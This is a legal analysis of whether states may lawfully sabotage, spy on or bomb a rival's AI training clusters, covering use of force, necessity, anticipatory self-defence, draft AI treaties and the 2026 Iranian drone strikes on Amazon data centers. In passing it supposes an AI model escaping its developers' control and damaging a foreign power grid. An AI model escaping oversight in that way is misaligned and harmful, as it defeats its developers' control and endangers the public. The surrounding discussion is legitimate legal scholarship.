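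Burning out the chips would less clearly be an armed attack. The Tallinn experts would treat significant destruction of property as an armed attack even without casualties. Governments usually give more severe examples, such as New Zealand's case of malware that disables a nuclear reactor's cooling and kills people. Norway refers to severe damage to critical infrastructure, and State B could argue that its leading AI cluster is critical infrastructure. Other governments might be unconvinced if State B's hospitals, banks and power stations were working normally the next day. They would have more reason to agree if the malware started a fire that killed technicians, or if the cluster's sudden shutdown damaged the electricity grid. The experts agreed that all reasonably foreseeable consequences count when assessing whether an operation is an armed attack.

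State A might say that its hackers only meant to copy the weights and that their software crashed the cooling system by accident. Buchan reports that most scholars who have considered the question require an intention to use force against the target state, so they would find no breach of Article 2(4). Buchan disagrees and argues that the prohibition applies regardless of fault. Most of the Tallinn experts took the same approach to armed attacks and looked only at scale and effects. This seems the better rule for victims, who can see the burned chips but not the attacker's intentions, though it would treat a botched theft as a use of force.

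Buchan concludes from state practice that installing destructive malware in another state's networks without activating it is not a use of force, however deep the intrusion, although it may be a threat of force.

State A could also give the malware to a private group and train its members to use it. The court held in *Nicaragua* that arming and training the contras was a use of force, but merely funding them was not. The Tallinn experts likewise concluded that giving an organized group destructive malware and training is a use of force, but merely funding it is not. State A could therefore breach Article 2(4) even if it did not control the group closely enough to be responsible for the attack. France says that even financing people to carry out cyberattacks against it could be a use of force, which goes further than the court did.

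### A drone or a missile

Operation 6 is a drone or missile strike, so classifying it requires no analogy with bombing. If the strike damages the cluster, it is a use of force, although it is disputed whether trivial harm is enough.

A missile that destroys much of a large data center is almost certainly an armed attack as well. The court excluded a "mere frontier incident" in *Nicaragua*, but it has since indicated that an attack on a single military ship or installation might be enough. A small drone strike that cracks a few roof panels is a more doubtful case, except on the American view. If the drone only flies over and takes photographs, it violates State B's sovereignty but uses no force. Buchan points out that States do not treat flights by foreign military aircraft through their airspace as a breach of Article 2(4).

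If sabotage of an American company's data center in the Gulf amounts to an armed attack, the state where the data center stands is a victim. It is unclear whether the United States is one too. For property abroad, the Tallinn experts found no firm rule and would consider how much damage the attacker did, whether the property was public or private, and whether the attacker chose it because of its nationality. A private data center is a weaker basis for an American claim than a military base would be, even if the attacker chose it because it was American.

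### Very large losses without physical damage

States rejected a proposal to include economic coercion in the prohibition of force when they drafted the UN Charter, and they again declined to include it when they negotiated the 1970 Friendly Relations Declaration. An embargo can therefore ruin an economy without counting as a use of force. Some governments now think this exclusion may not suit cyber operations, which can shut down a bank or a power grid without physically damaging anything.

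The table shows what eight governments have said about the threshold. The statements come from CCDCOE, except those of Denmark and Singapore, which Schmitt and Pakkam quote.

| Government | Type of non-physical harm | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Norway (2021) | Severe disruption of the state's functioning, or widespread economic effects and destabilization | Can be force |
| Ireland (2023) | Significant loss of function in critical infrastructure | Can be force |
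| Singapore (2021) | Sustained, long-term outage of critical infrastructure | Can be an armed attack |
| France (2019) | Non-physical effects in general | Does not rule out force |
| Netherlands (2019) | Very serious financial or economic impact | Does not rule out force |
| Denmark (2023) | Significant economic damage from a malfunctioning financial system | Does not rule out force |
| Italy (2021) | Interruption of essential services | Controversial, but including it could be justified |
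| Israel (2020) | Non-physical effects in general | May need further study as practice develops |

France has also said that an operation causing considerable economic damage could be an armed attack, and according to Schmitt and Pakkam it is the only state to say so unambiguously. Buchan adds New Zealand, Costa Rica and the European Union to those that accept some non-physical harm as force. The United States still compares an operation's effects with the physical damage a bomb or missile would do. Finland says that a collapse of a state's financial system "merits further consideration".

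Buchan supports counting serious damage to computer systems and data as force but would leave out purely economic harm, because Article 2(4) is about violence and other rules can deal with the rest. The Tallinn experts disagreed about whether a cyber operation that crashes the New York Stock Exchange would be an armed attack. Some did not regard financial loss as the kind of damage required, while others thought the consequences would be catastrophic enough. Governments have not agreed even on general wording. The National (2026) reports that, after five years of negotiations, objections led a UN working group to drop a proposed sentence on when a cyber operation amounts to force.

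These positions help State B less than they might seem to. Suppose State A secretly ruins every large training run in State B for three years, costing the companies $60 billion but damaging no chips. The Netherlands might consider this serious enough to count as force. Norway would ask whether the losses destabilized State B, and a rich country could absorb them while its public services ran as usual. If AI companies' shares fell and the wider stock market followed, State A would say that investors had caused the crash, which would weaken State B's case that the sabotage directly caused the harm. Under present law, most governments would probably not call even this campaign a use of force.

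State B has a stronger case if the cluster runs finished models that other people depend on. Malware that shuts down the cluster for a month, along with the hospital, bank and telephone systems that rely on it, comes close to the Irish, Norwegian and Singaporean descriptions. State B's case is also stronger if some military systems depend on the models. Poland lists the deactivation of a missile defense system as a possible use of force, so disabling a model that such a system needs could qualify even if the financial loss is small.

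### A promise to bomb data centers

Article 2(4) also prohibits threats. In its 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice held that if a use of force would be unlawful, threatening it is unlawful too. Rule 70 of the Manual applies the same principle to cyber operations. The court gave the example of a state threatening force to make another "follow or not follow certain political or economic paths", which could include decisions about developing AI.

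Suppose State A declares that it will bomb any data center that trains a model above a certain size. State B has not agreed to the limit and is building a cluster that could exceed it. The threat is specific, and State A has the missiles to carry it out. If the bombing would be unlawful, the declaration already violates Article 2(4), even if State B stops building and State A never fires. Exceeding State A's limit is not in itself an armed attack, so for the bombing to be lawful, State A would have to show that State B's project gave it a right of self-defence or obtain authorization from the UN Security Council.

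State A might object that its declaration named no country, and Finland says that a threat must be "sufficiently precise" and directed against another state. But if State B has the only foreign cluster near the limit, everyone will know whom State A means. A vaguer statement that "all options remain open" would be harder to condemn. The Tallinn experts do not consider building missiles or cyber weapons a threat in itself, because a threat must be communicated, explicitly or implicitly. They could not agree on whether it counts as a threat when a government can carry out what it threatens but clearly does not intend to.

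Proposals by private authors are not threats by a state. MIRI quotes a 2023 op-ed by its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, calling for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", including in countries outside the agreement. Governments that adopted and announced that policy would be making a threat. A treaty among them could not remove the rights of a country that never joined.

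This is a serious problem for the idea that threats alone can restrain AI development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a possible "Threat of Sabotage" regime in which states keep their AI development at a low level because rivals might otherwise attack it, in extreme cases by destroying data centers or chip supply chains. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend an escalation ladder for such attacks. A state that announces the lower rungs may breach only the rule against intervention, but a state that announces the ladder's physical strikes, or promises to use malware that burns out chips, threatens force.

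State A's threat differs from nuclear deterrence, which supporters might cite because states have practiced it openly for decades. The International Court of Justice declined to rule on that policy in 1996, but a nuclear power can say that it is threatening to respond to an armed attack, which the Charter allows if the response would be lawful self-defence. State A can't say this, because it is threatening to respond to a training run.

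## Legal grounds that could excuse an otherwise unlawful operation

State A may admit that its operation against State B's cluster would normally break international law but still argue that it did nothing wrong. Its argument would start from the fear that State B is close to building a dangerous AI system. Five legal grounds might cover such a case: countermeasures, necessity, self-defence, authorization by the UN Security Council and State B's own consent. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) sets out the conditions for countermeasures, necessity and consent, and State A has to show that it meets them.

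### Countermeasures

A countermeasure responds to a breach, so State A must show that State B has already violated an obligation it owes to State A. Training a large model does not violate any general rule of international law, and fear of what State B may do in the future does not justify a countermeasure.

The clearest breach would be of a treaty that caps the size of AI training runs, though no such treaty exists. If one had many members, each could probably respond to State B's violation. The commission treats disarmament treaties this way because one member's cheating undermines every other member's reason to comply.

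Alternatively, State A could rely on the duty to take reasonable care to prevent serious harm in other countries. According to the commission, a state breaches an obligation to prevent an event only when the event occurs, but State A wants to act before an AI system escapes control. But State B may also have a duty to assess the risk, which it can breach before any harm occurs. In 2015 the International Court of Justice found that Costa Rica had broken international law by building a road along a river without first assessing the environmental risk to Nicaragua, even though Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. State B might similarly breach its duty by letting a company train a dangerous model without a serious safety assessment. No court has extended the duty from the environment to AI, and State B would deny that the risk was large enough to trigger it.

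Even if State B has committed a breach, State A may respond only to make it comply, not to punish it. The response must not involve force, and it must be proportionate to the injury and reversible as far as possible. State A should call on State B to comply, announce what it intends to do and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights. Britain denies that a state must always give notice before a covert cyber countermeasure.

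Ruining 80 days of training is a poor countermeasure if State B's breach was failing to assess a risk, because the damage is largely irreversible and gives State B no particular reason to carry out an assessment. State A would have a better case if it encrypted the company's saved models and offered the key in exchange for the assessment. Malware that burns out chips is almost certainly a use of force, which countermeasures cannot involve.

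State A also acts at its own risk. If State B had assessed the model properly, State A's operation is a breach, even if its suspicion was sincere. If the malware spreads to a cluster in State C, State A has no excuse toward State C, because State C did nothing wrong.

### Necessity

State A may be able to invoke necessity even if State B has broken no rule. Under Article 25 of the commission's articles, the act must be the only way to safeguard an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril", and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of State B or of the international community as a whole. State A cannot invoke necessity if it contributed to the danger, or if the obligation it broke excludes that defence.

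The leading case on necessity is *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1997. Hungary had abandoned its part of a Danube dam project that it had agreed by treaty to build with Czechoslovakia, and argued that the dams endangered the environment, including Budapest's drinking water. The court accepted that necessity exists in customary international law and that protecting the environment can be an essential interest. It still rejected the plea, because the dangers were uncertain and Hungary could have dealt with them in other ways. The court said that a peril must be more than possible, but that a distant peril can count as imminent if its realization is no "less certain and inevitable" for being far off. It also said that the state invoking necessity is not the sole judge of whether it has met the conditions.

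#### Whether an uncertain catastrophe qualifies

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) reports that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10 percent. Extinction would be far graver than anything Hungary feared, but at those odds it is neither certain nor inevitable, so State A would lose if a court applied the *Gabčíkovo* wording strictly.

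State A's best reply is to cite the commission's commentary, under which some uncertainty about the future does not necessarily defeat the plea if the evidence reasonably available clearly establishes the peril. Evidence can clearly establish a risk that is unlikely to materialize. If engineers showed that a bridge had a one-in-ten chance of collapsing this month, nobody would call the danger speculative. This reading of Article 25 seems sensible because a rule that required near certainty would be useless against rare disasters.

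The 10 percent estimate doesn't solve State A's problem of proof, because it concerns future AI development in general, while State A has to justify sabotaging one training run by one company. State A would need evidence that this run is likely to produce a dangerous system, and that the danger is close. A foreign government would know less than the developers about what the model could do, and MIRI points out that even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and that its abilities can grow considerably after training.

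State A must also show that sabotage is the only way to avert the danger. The commission excludes the plea if other lawful means are available, even if they cost more or are less convenient. State A would have to explain why negotiations, export controls or an appeal to the Security Council could not work. If sabotage only delays the project, State B can also argue that the sabotage does not remove the peril. State A might answer that a few months' delay would leave time for a treaty, but this is credible only if State A is actually trying to negotiate one.

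The condition about contributing to the danger could defeat State A's defence if State A is racing to build the same kind of system. The commission requires the contribution to be substantial, and a leading AI power whose own projects push State B to hurry may well meet that test. State A would have a stronger defence if it had first stopped its own large training runs.

Much also depends on what State A fears. If it fears that nobody will be able to control the system, the peril also threatens State B, and State A can argue that stopping the run serves everyone's interests. If it fears that State B will control the system and become much more powerful, it is complaining about the balance of power, and State B's security interest is as essential as State A's.

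#### Whether necessity can excuse force

Necessity cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that states cannot agree to set it aside. The prohibition of aggression is such a norm. Some lawyers argue that smaller uses of force are not aggression, so necessity might excuse them. The more common view is that the UN Charter's ban on force has only the exceptions the Charter lists, which do not include necessity.

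Little state practice supports a necessity defense. In 1967 Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a wrecked oil tanker outside its territorial waters, to burn off the oil, and no state protested. But a wreck at sea is very different from a computing cluster on another state's territory. Belgium offered necessity as a fallback defense of NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, but the International Court of Justice dismissed the case without ruling on that defense.

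At most, then, necessity could excuse copying the weights or spoiling the training run, but not using destructive malware or a missile. Even if the plea succeeded, State A might still owe compensation, because the commission's articles leave open whether compensation is due for losses the act causes. If the company lost $250 million worth of computing time, State B could still claim that amount.

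### Self-defence before an attack

Self-defence is the only ground on which State A may use force without anyone else's permission. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right "if an armed attack occurs". Some states and scholars read this literally. Many others accept that a state may also act against an imminent attack, which is the position in Rule 73 of *Tallinn Manual 2.0*. On either view, self-defence must be necessary and proportionate, as the International Law Commission notes.

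The *Caroline* affair of 1837 produced the traditional test for using force in self-defence before an attack occurs. British forces from Canada crossed the Niagara River, seized the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying Canadian rebels, and set it on fire. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A government that spent months studying satellite images of a computing cluster before sabotaging it would have difficulty meeting this test, because it had time to deliberate.

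Most of the Tallinn experts preferred a more flexible standard, because modern attacks can arrive without visible preparation. Under this standard, a state may act only once its opponent has clearly committed itself to an armed attack and the state would lose its chance to defend itself effectively by waiting. This point, which lawyers call the last window of opportunity, may come well before the attack.

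Suppose State B has decided to use its newest model next week to disable State A's air defenses before a bombing campaign, and State A can prevent this only by destroying the cluster tonight. Under the last-window standard, State A may strike. Now suppose State B is only training a model that could someday help it do the same. This might be State A's last chance to stop State B from gaining the ability, but State B has not committed to any attack. A strike would be preventive, meaning it targets a danger that might not develop. The Institute of International Law (2026), an association of leading international lawyers, recalled its 2007 resolution that preventive self-defence has no basis in international law.

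Supporters of early action can argue that AI makes waiting unreasonable. MIRI describes a very short distance between acceptable uses of AI, such as writing software, and a decisive weapon, such as one that disables a nuclear arsenal. State A might therefore have no time to respond once it saw proof of hostile intent. This is a serious practical point, but it would apply to almost any advanced AI project and would give State B the same right to bomb State A's clusters.

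Self-defence is an even weaker justification when the fear is that developers will lose control of a model. If a model escaped its developers in State B and damaged State A's power grid, State B would have caused an accident, perhaps through negligence, rather than chosen to attack. State A might have a claim against State B for failing to prevent harm, but it is doubtful that the damage would count as an armed attack by State B.

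### Osirak

States have argued about preventive force mainly over nuclear programs. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it went into operation. Israel called the attack self-defence. It said that Iraq wanted the reactor for nuclear weapons that would threaten Israel's existence, and that bombing it after it started up would have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. State A might similarly argue that it had to act against a training run before it finished because acting later would be worse or impossible.

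The Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487 twelve days later. The resolution "strongly condemns" the attack as a clear violation of the Charter. The Council also considered Iraq entitled to redress and recognized its right to develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. State B could claim a similar right to develop AI, which has many more civilian uses than a reactor.

The resolution leaves some questions about acting early open. The United States voted for it but said it considered the attack unlawful because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means, which left room for a strike after diplomacy had failed. Few governments condemned Israel for destroying a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, but Israel didn't acknowledge that strike until 2018, so until then other states had no official legal claim to accept or reject. Osirak remains the stronger precedent because Israel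 defended its attack openly and the council rejected the defense.

### The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities and other targets on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. Lawyers were mostly critical. Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026) argues that the nuclear threat was not imminent, but that when Israel attacked, it was already defending itself against an ongoing armed attack by Iran and its allied militias. Michael Schmitt, who directed the Tallinn Manual, was open to treating Israel's attack as lawful anticipatory self-defence.

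On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Schmitt and two colleagues had said beforehand that no similar justification existed this time. The 2025 strikes had set back Iran's nuclear program, and a ceasefire had ended most of the fighting, so it was harder to call the threat imminent or the earlier attack ongoing.

Israel's defense minister called the operation pre-emptive, according to Middle East Eye. Israel also said that it was striking within an existing armed conflict, and Just Security reconstructs the rest of its case as a claim that Iran's rebuilding left a "last window of opportunity". The American explanations varied:

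- Mike Waltz, the ambassador to the UN, described 47 years of Iranian hostility and terrorism as a series of armed attacks.
- President Trump said that Iran was going to attack first.
- Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, at first suggested that an Israeli attack would have led Iran to retaliate against American forces, but later retreated from this.
- In April, the State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, argued that the strikes belonged to an armed conflict that had begun before February and were also collective self-defence of Israel, as Open Legal Blog Archive (2026) records.

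In *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, Brian Finucane (2026) finds that the letter the United States sent to the Security Council did not identify a legal basis for the attack. Rubinstein's argument is the most careful of the four, but it depends on whether the earlier fighting amounted to an armed attack that was still under way. If years of hostility were enough, two rivals that had long hacked each other could bomb each other's data centers at any time. In the 2003 *Oil Platforms* case, the International Court of Justice required the United States to identify the specific attacks it was responding to and to show how its targets were connected to them.

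#### How other states reacted

Most international lawyers considered the February 2026 attack illegal, but many governments did not say so. Canada, Australia, Ukraine and Albania supported it. Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and New Zealand supported its aims without judging its legality. Spain was the first EU country to oppose it explicitly, and Italy later joined Spain in rejecting its legality. China and Russia condemned it, and the African Union condemned both the attack and Iran's response. Belgium's foreign minister conceded that the attack did not comply with the norms but called it justified for global security.

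These statements show that a state can attack an unpopular government's nuclear program and suffer few diplomatic consequences, but they are weak evidence that the law has changed. In statements collected by Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026), Canada and Australia supported preventing an Iranian nuclear weapon without mentioning a right of preventive self-defence. Britain, France and Germany stressed that they had not taken part. The attackers claimed ordinary self-defence, and the International Court of Justice held in *Nicaragua* that a state tends to confirm a rule when it defends its conduct by invoking an exception to it.

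State A's case for attacking an AI project would be weaker than the case for attacking Iran. Iran had promised by treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the Security Council had repeatedly imposed sanctions on its nuclear program. Iran had also fired missiles at Israel, and its leaders had called for Israel's destruction for decades. State B has not agreed to any limits on AI or attacked anyone. If most lawyers reject the justification for attacking Iran in 2026, they are unlikely to accept it for bombing a commercial data center.

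The war also shows that a state with a claim of self-defence must still choose lawful targets. Opinio Juris' *The Best Available Self-Defense* (2026) treats American bases in the Gulf as military objectives for Iran, but finds no theory of self-defence that covers Iran's strikes on gas facilities and a hotel in Gulf states that had not attacked it. By the same reasoning, American ownership alone would not make a data center in one of those states a lawful target of self-defence.

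#### Self-preservation

Just Security also discusses an older and more radical idea, that the law cannot stop a state from protecting itself against a threat to its existence. On this view, it would be absurd to make Israel wait until a nuclear strike had happened or was imminent while the Security Council did nothing. People who expect superintelligence to cause human extinction could make the same argument about a greater threat.

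The argument has some support in the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The court could not decide whether using them would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake. But it was discussing how a state might defend itself, and it did not say that a threat to survival removes the requirement of an armed attack. If each government could decide for itself that a rival's technology threatened its survival, both sides in an AI race might honestly reach that conclusion at the same time, and the ban on force would stop working when tensions were highest.

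### The Security Council and the veto

The Security Council can authorize an operation that would be unlawful if State A acted alone. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order sanctions or authorize force. A threat to the peace need not involve illegal conduct or an imminent attack. In 2014 the council applied the term to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. It could also apply it to an AI project that might escape control, so this ground is the best suited to cases where a catastrophe is possible but uncertain.

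A Security Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members: Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States. A state involved in a dispute must abstain from some votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes under Chapter VII. China and the United States, which lead in AI, can therefore each block any Chapter VII measure against themselves. The council could realistically authorize action only against a project in a country that no permanent member wanted to protect.

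The Charter does not give states more freedom to act alone when a veto blocks action against a real danger, though some argue that they should have it. Such a rule would be odd, because a veto meant to prevent an attack would then permit it. Still, Just Security warns that if the system keeps failing to deal with serious threats, powerful states will go on taking the law into their own hands. That is a reason to agree on rules before a crisis, while both sides can still accept limits on their own projects.

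### Spying by agreement: national technical means

A state can consent to an act that would otherwise violate its rights, and it can do so in advance by treaty. Arms control agreements have used such consent to make spying less dangerous. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defenses against nuclear missiles. Under Article XII, each side was to check the other's compliance using "national technical means", an intentionally general term for its own satellites and other remote sensors. Neither side could interfere with these means or deliberately hide what they were meant to detect. According to Michael Krepon, the treaty and a companion agreement of the same year were the first arms control agreements to protect monitoring satellites.

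The treaty did not make all espionage lawful. Each side had to use its technical means "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". Satellite photography already met this condition, so the treaty mainly added protection against interference and concealment. It did not permit either side to fly spy planes over the other's territory or recruit its officials. The protection covered only verification of the treaty and ended when the treaty did. The United States withdrew in June 2002, as Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* records. New START, a later treaty on American and Russian nuclear forces with similar protections, expired in February 2026.

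The method would be harder to apply to AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check. For example, inspectors could tell two outwardly identical Soviet missiles apart by the neutrons their warheads emitted. No comparable measurement exists for detecting a dangerous model.

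Scher and colleagues copy the language of the ABM Treaty almost word for word into Article X of their draft agreement. A companion draft, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, goes further by including "cyber" capabilities in its definition of national technical means. Suppose State A hides monitoring software in State B's cluster to count the computations in each training run. If the treaty covers the software, State B has consented to it and cannot complain of a violation of sovereignty. But State B might then be unlawfully interfering with verification if the company running the cluster finds and deletes the software, and encrypting the company's weights against thieves might count as deliberate concealment.

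The draft does not make clear whether members may intrude into foreign networks, because it also keeps the requirement to respect general principles of international law. If that requirement rules out such intrusions, the word "cyber" adds little. Otherwise, members might have to leave their most valuable systems open to one another's intelligence services. A workable treaty would need to list the permitted methods and protect ordinary security measures.

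Both drafts also encourage members to look for dangerous AI projects in countries that have not joined. Those countries have not consented, so the ordinary law on espionage would still apply to them.

### Enforcement clauses in draft AI treaties

Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs using more than 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations, about a quarter of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025. Article XII of their draft allows any member to take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in violation of the rules. These actions may target members or non-members and include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware.

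The clause has safeguards. Except in emergencies, a member must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the member must publicly explain its purpose and the conditions for ending it. The coalition's Executive Council reviews the action afterwards. The United States and China would be the Council's first members, so either country would sit on the body reviewing its own strike.

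#### Members

The clause would probably make limited sabotage between members lawful, because they have consented to it. They also promise not to retaliate against it.

Advance consent to missile strikes is more doubtful. States sometimes agree to future military intervention, as the African Union's members did for cases such as genocide. Some lawyers accept this, arguing that force a state has agreed to is not force against it. Others answer that states cannot sign away the protection of a peremptory norm, and that consent must still exist when the missiles are launched. In a 2005 case between Congo and Uganda, the International Court of Justice held that Congo had been free to withdraw its consent to the presence of Ugandan troops at any time. State B would certainly try to withdraw its consent before an attack, and State A would say that the treaty did not allow withdrawal.

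#### Non-members

The training limit would not bind a non-member, so exceeding it would not be a breach that justified countermeasures. Another draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, has its members affirm that AI poses risks at least as severe as nuclear war. A member might then find it hard to deny that a dangerous project creates a grave peril, but a non-member could still dispute it.

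Article XII invokes self-defence to avoid this problem. Members would recognize that superintelligence anywhere threatens them all, and that self-defence may require pre-emptive action. But a group of states cannot expand Article 51 of the Charter by agreeing on a broader version of it, and under Article 103, members' Charter obligations prevail over those under other treaties. A strike on a non-member's cluster would still require an actual or imminent armed attack. The companion draft departs further from Article 51 by presuming that any unauthorized AI development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence. That presumption could cover a university that trained a weather-forecasting model larger than the limits allow. The draft acknowledges that it was written by people not well versed in international law.

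The precedents that both drafts cite for Protective Actions show that states sometimes use force to stop weapons programs, but they are weak evidence that doing so is legal. No state has publicly defended Stuxnet as lawful, and the legality of the 2025 strikes on Iran is disputed. In 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq after it obstructed weapons inspections, and argued that earlier Security Council resolutions allowed the bombing. Russia and China rejected that reading.

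#### States that leave

Article XV lets a member withdraw after twelve months' notice, but the member must first give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable, and it remains exposed to Protective Actions after it leaves. A treaty can provide that some duties continue after withdrawal, so the coalition might be able to insist that the member surrender its chips. A former member is much less likely to remain bound by its consent to being bombed.

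Scher and colleagues cite North Korea, which announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and came under UN sanctions after its nuclear test in 2006. The Security Council ordered those sanctions but did not order military strikes. It has authority over North Korea because the country is a UN member, whether or not it belongs to any arms control treaty. A coalition that included the United States and China could also go through the council. If nine members voted in favor and Britain, France and Russia did not veto the resolution, the council could authorize force against an AI project in a country that had left the treaty or never joined it.

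## When a data center becomes a military objective

Whether the cluster is a military objective matters only in armed conflict. Once State A and State B are at war, State A may attack the cluster only if it is a military objective, regardless of which state started the war.

After the American and Israeli attack of 28 February 2026, Iran launched hundreds of drones and missiles at neighboring states. In Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt explain that these attacks put Iran in an armed conflict with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain, because Iran struck more than the American bases there. The law of armed conflict therefore governed Iran's choice of targets in both countries, even if Iran had no right under the UN Charter to attack either.

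### The definition

Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets two conditions for an object to be a military objective. First, the object must make "an effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use. Second, destroying, capturing or neutralizing it must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. Schmitt (2026) stresses in *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* that an object must meet both conditions. An object that fails either condition is civilian, and no party may deliberately attack it.

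More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but Iran, Israel and the United States have not. The definition binds them anyway, as customary international law. According to CCDCOE's *Military objectives*, treaties that apply in civil wars contain an identical definition, and in 2016 the State Department's legal adviser, Brian Egan, listed it among the rules the United States regards as customary. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop the law of armed conflict, considers the definition customary in all armed conflicts.

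#### Nature, location, purpose and use

An object's nature is its built-in military character. France gives the example of military command and surveillance networks. Location covers objects that matter because of where they are, such as a bridge on an army's route. Moffet and Travers's *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* applies this criterion to a data center inside a secure military area, since an army may want its computers close to the fighting. Use means what the object does now, and purpose means what its users intend it to do later.

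Whether a data center is a military objective usually depends on its use and purpose. A commercial data center has no military character of its own, but the same servers can run a shop's website and, hours later, an army's software. Just Security describes reports that an Israeli intelligence unit stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands. Microsoft cut off the unit's access in October 2025, which ended a military use of the buildings without any physical change to them.

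#### How close the contribution must be

The threshold for an effective contribution is fairly low. A data center meets it if it processes military intelligence, supports the planning of operations or powers military AI. Just Security contrasts such a center with one that only stores personnel records of civilian government employees who do no military work, such as park rangers employed by the US Army Corps of Engineers.

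Lawyers disagree about how directly a data center must contribute to military action to become a military objective. The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* holds that the contribution need not be "direct" or "proximate". A study group of the International Law Association, a body of international lawyers, requires "a proximate nexus between the object and the fighting". A center that schedules ammunition deliveries to the front would pass both tests. A center that hosts the army's recruitment website might pass the American test but would probably fail the study group's.

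#### Backups and definite advantage

A military advantage is definite if it is concrete and perceptible. It need not be immediate, according to the American manual, but it can't be merely hypothetical. UNIDIR considers this requirement the central issue for data centers. Cloud companies keep copies of data and software at several sites, so an attacker who destroys one site may gain little.

UNIDIR holds that lawyers must assess the military advantage of attacking a data center without regard to backups. Just Security reaches nearly the same result, arguing that destroying one of several centers still offers a definite advantage, but that backups reduce the advantage an attacker weighs against civilian harm.

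Suppose State B's army sends 900 requests an hour to a targeting model that runs at two data centers, each able to handle 600. If State A destroys one center, 300 requests an hour go unanswered, and the advantage is obvious. If each center could handle all 900, the first strike would not disrupt the service, but it would leave the army without a spare, so a second strike would stop the system. State A could reasonably count the first strike as giving it a definite advantage if it planned both, just as an army that must destroy two bridges to stop a column may attack them one at a time.

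The argument is weaker if the company can move the work to any of forty other centers within minutes and State A can reach only one of them. Destroying that one would do almost nothing to State B's army. UNIDIR's rule seems too permissive here, because it would let State A ignore the company's ability to move the work, even though that determines whether State A gains anything from the attack.

### The strikes in the Gulf and Tehran

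Before dawn on 1 March 2026, Iranian Shahed 136 drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE. A third data center, in Bahrain, was damaged when a drone came down nearby, and it is unclear whether Iran was aiming at it. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* quotes Amazon's first notice, which mentioned only "objects" that had caused "sparks and fire". The company later described structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026).

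Amazon divides each region of its cloud into availability zones, which are separate data centers with their own power and cooling. A region is supposed to survive the loss of one zone. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE, according to Tom's Hardware. About 60 Amazon services failed in the region. SMEX, a digital rights organization in the Middle East and North Africa, names the taxi and delivery platform Careem and two payment companies among the businesses affected. Customers of some UAE banks also lost access to their banking apps.

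Iranian state television said that the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, had attacked the data centers "to identify the role" they played in the enemy's military and intelligence activities. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) reports a more specific Iranian claim, that the US military used the centers to host systems for intelligence analysis and war simulations.

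#### Later threats and strikes

On 11 March the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of targets that it called "enemy technology infrastructure". According to SMEX, the list included around 30 sites linked to Google, Microsoft, Palantir, IBM, Nvidia and Oracle. On 31 March, according to an article republished by Georgia Tech, Iranian state media threatened a longer list of American companies that also included Apple, Meta, Intel, Cisco and Dell.

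Iran struck an Amazon facility in Bahrain the next day, and Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire there, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026). Iranian state media also claimed an attack on an Oracle data center in Dubai on 2 April. On 21 July, after a ceasefire had collapsed, the IRGC said its cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. According to BTW Media, neither Amazon nor the Bahraini or American government confirmed this, and Amazon's status page showed no new damage.

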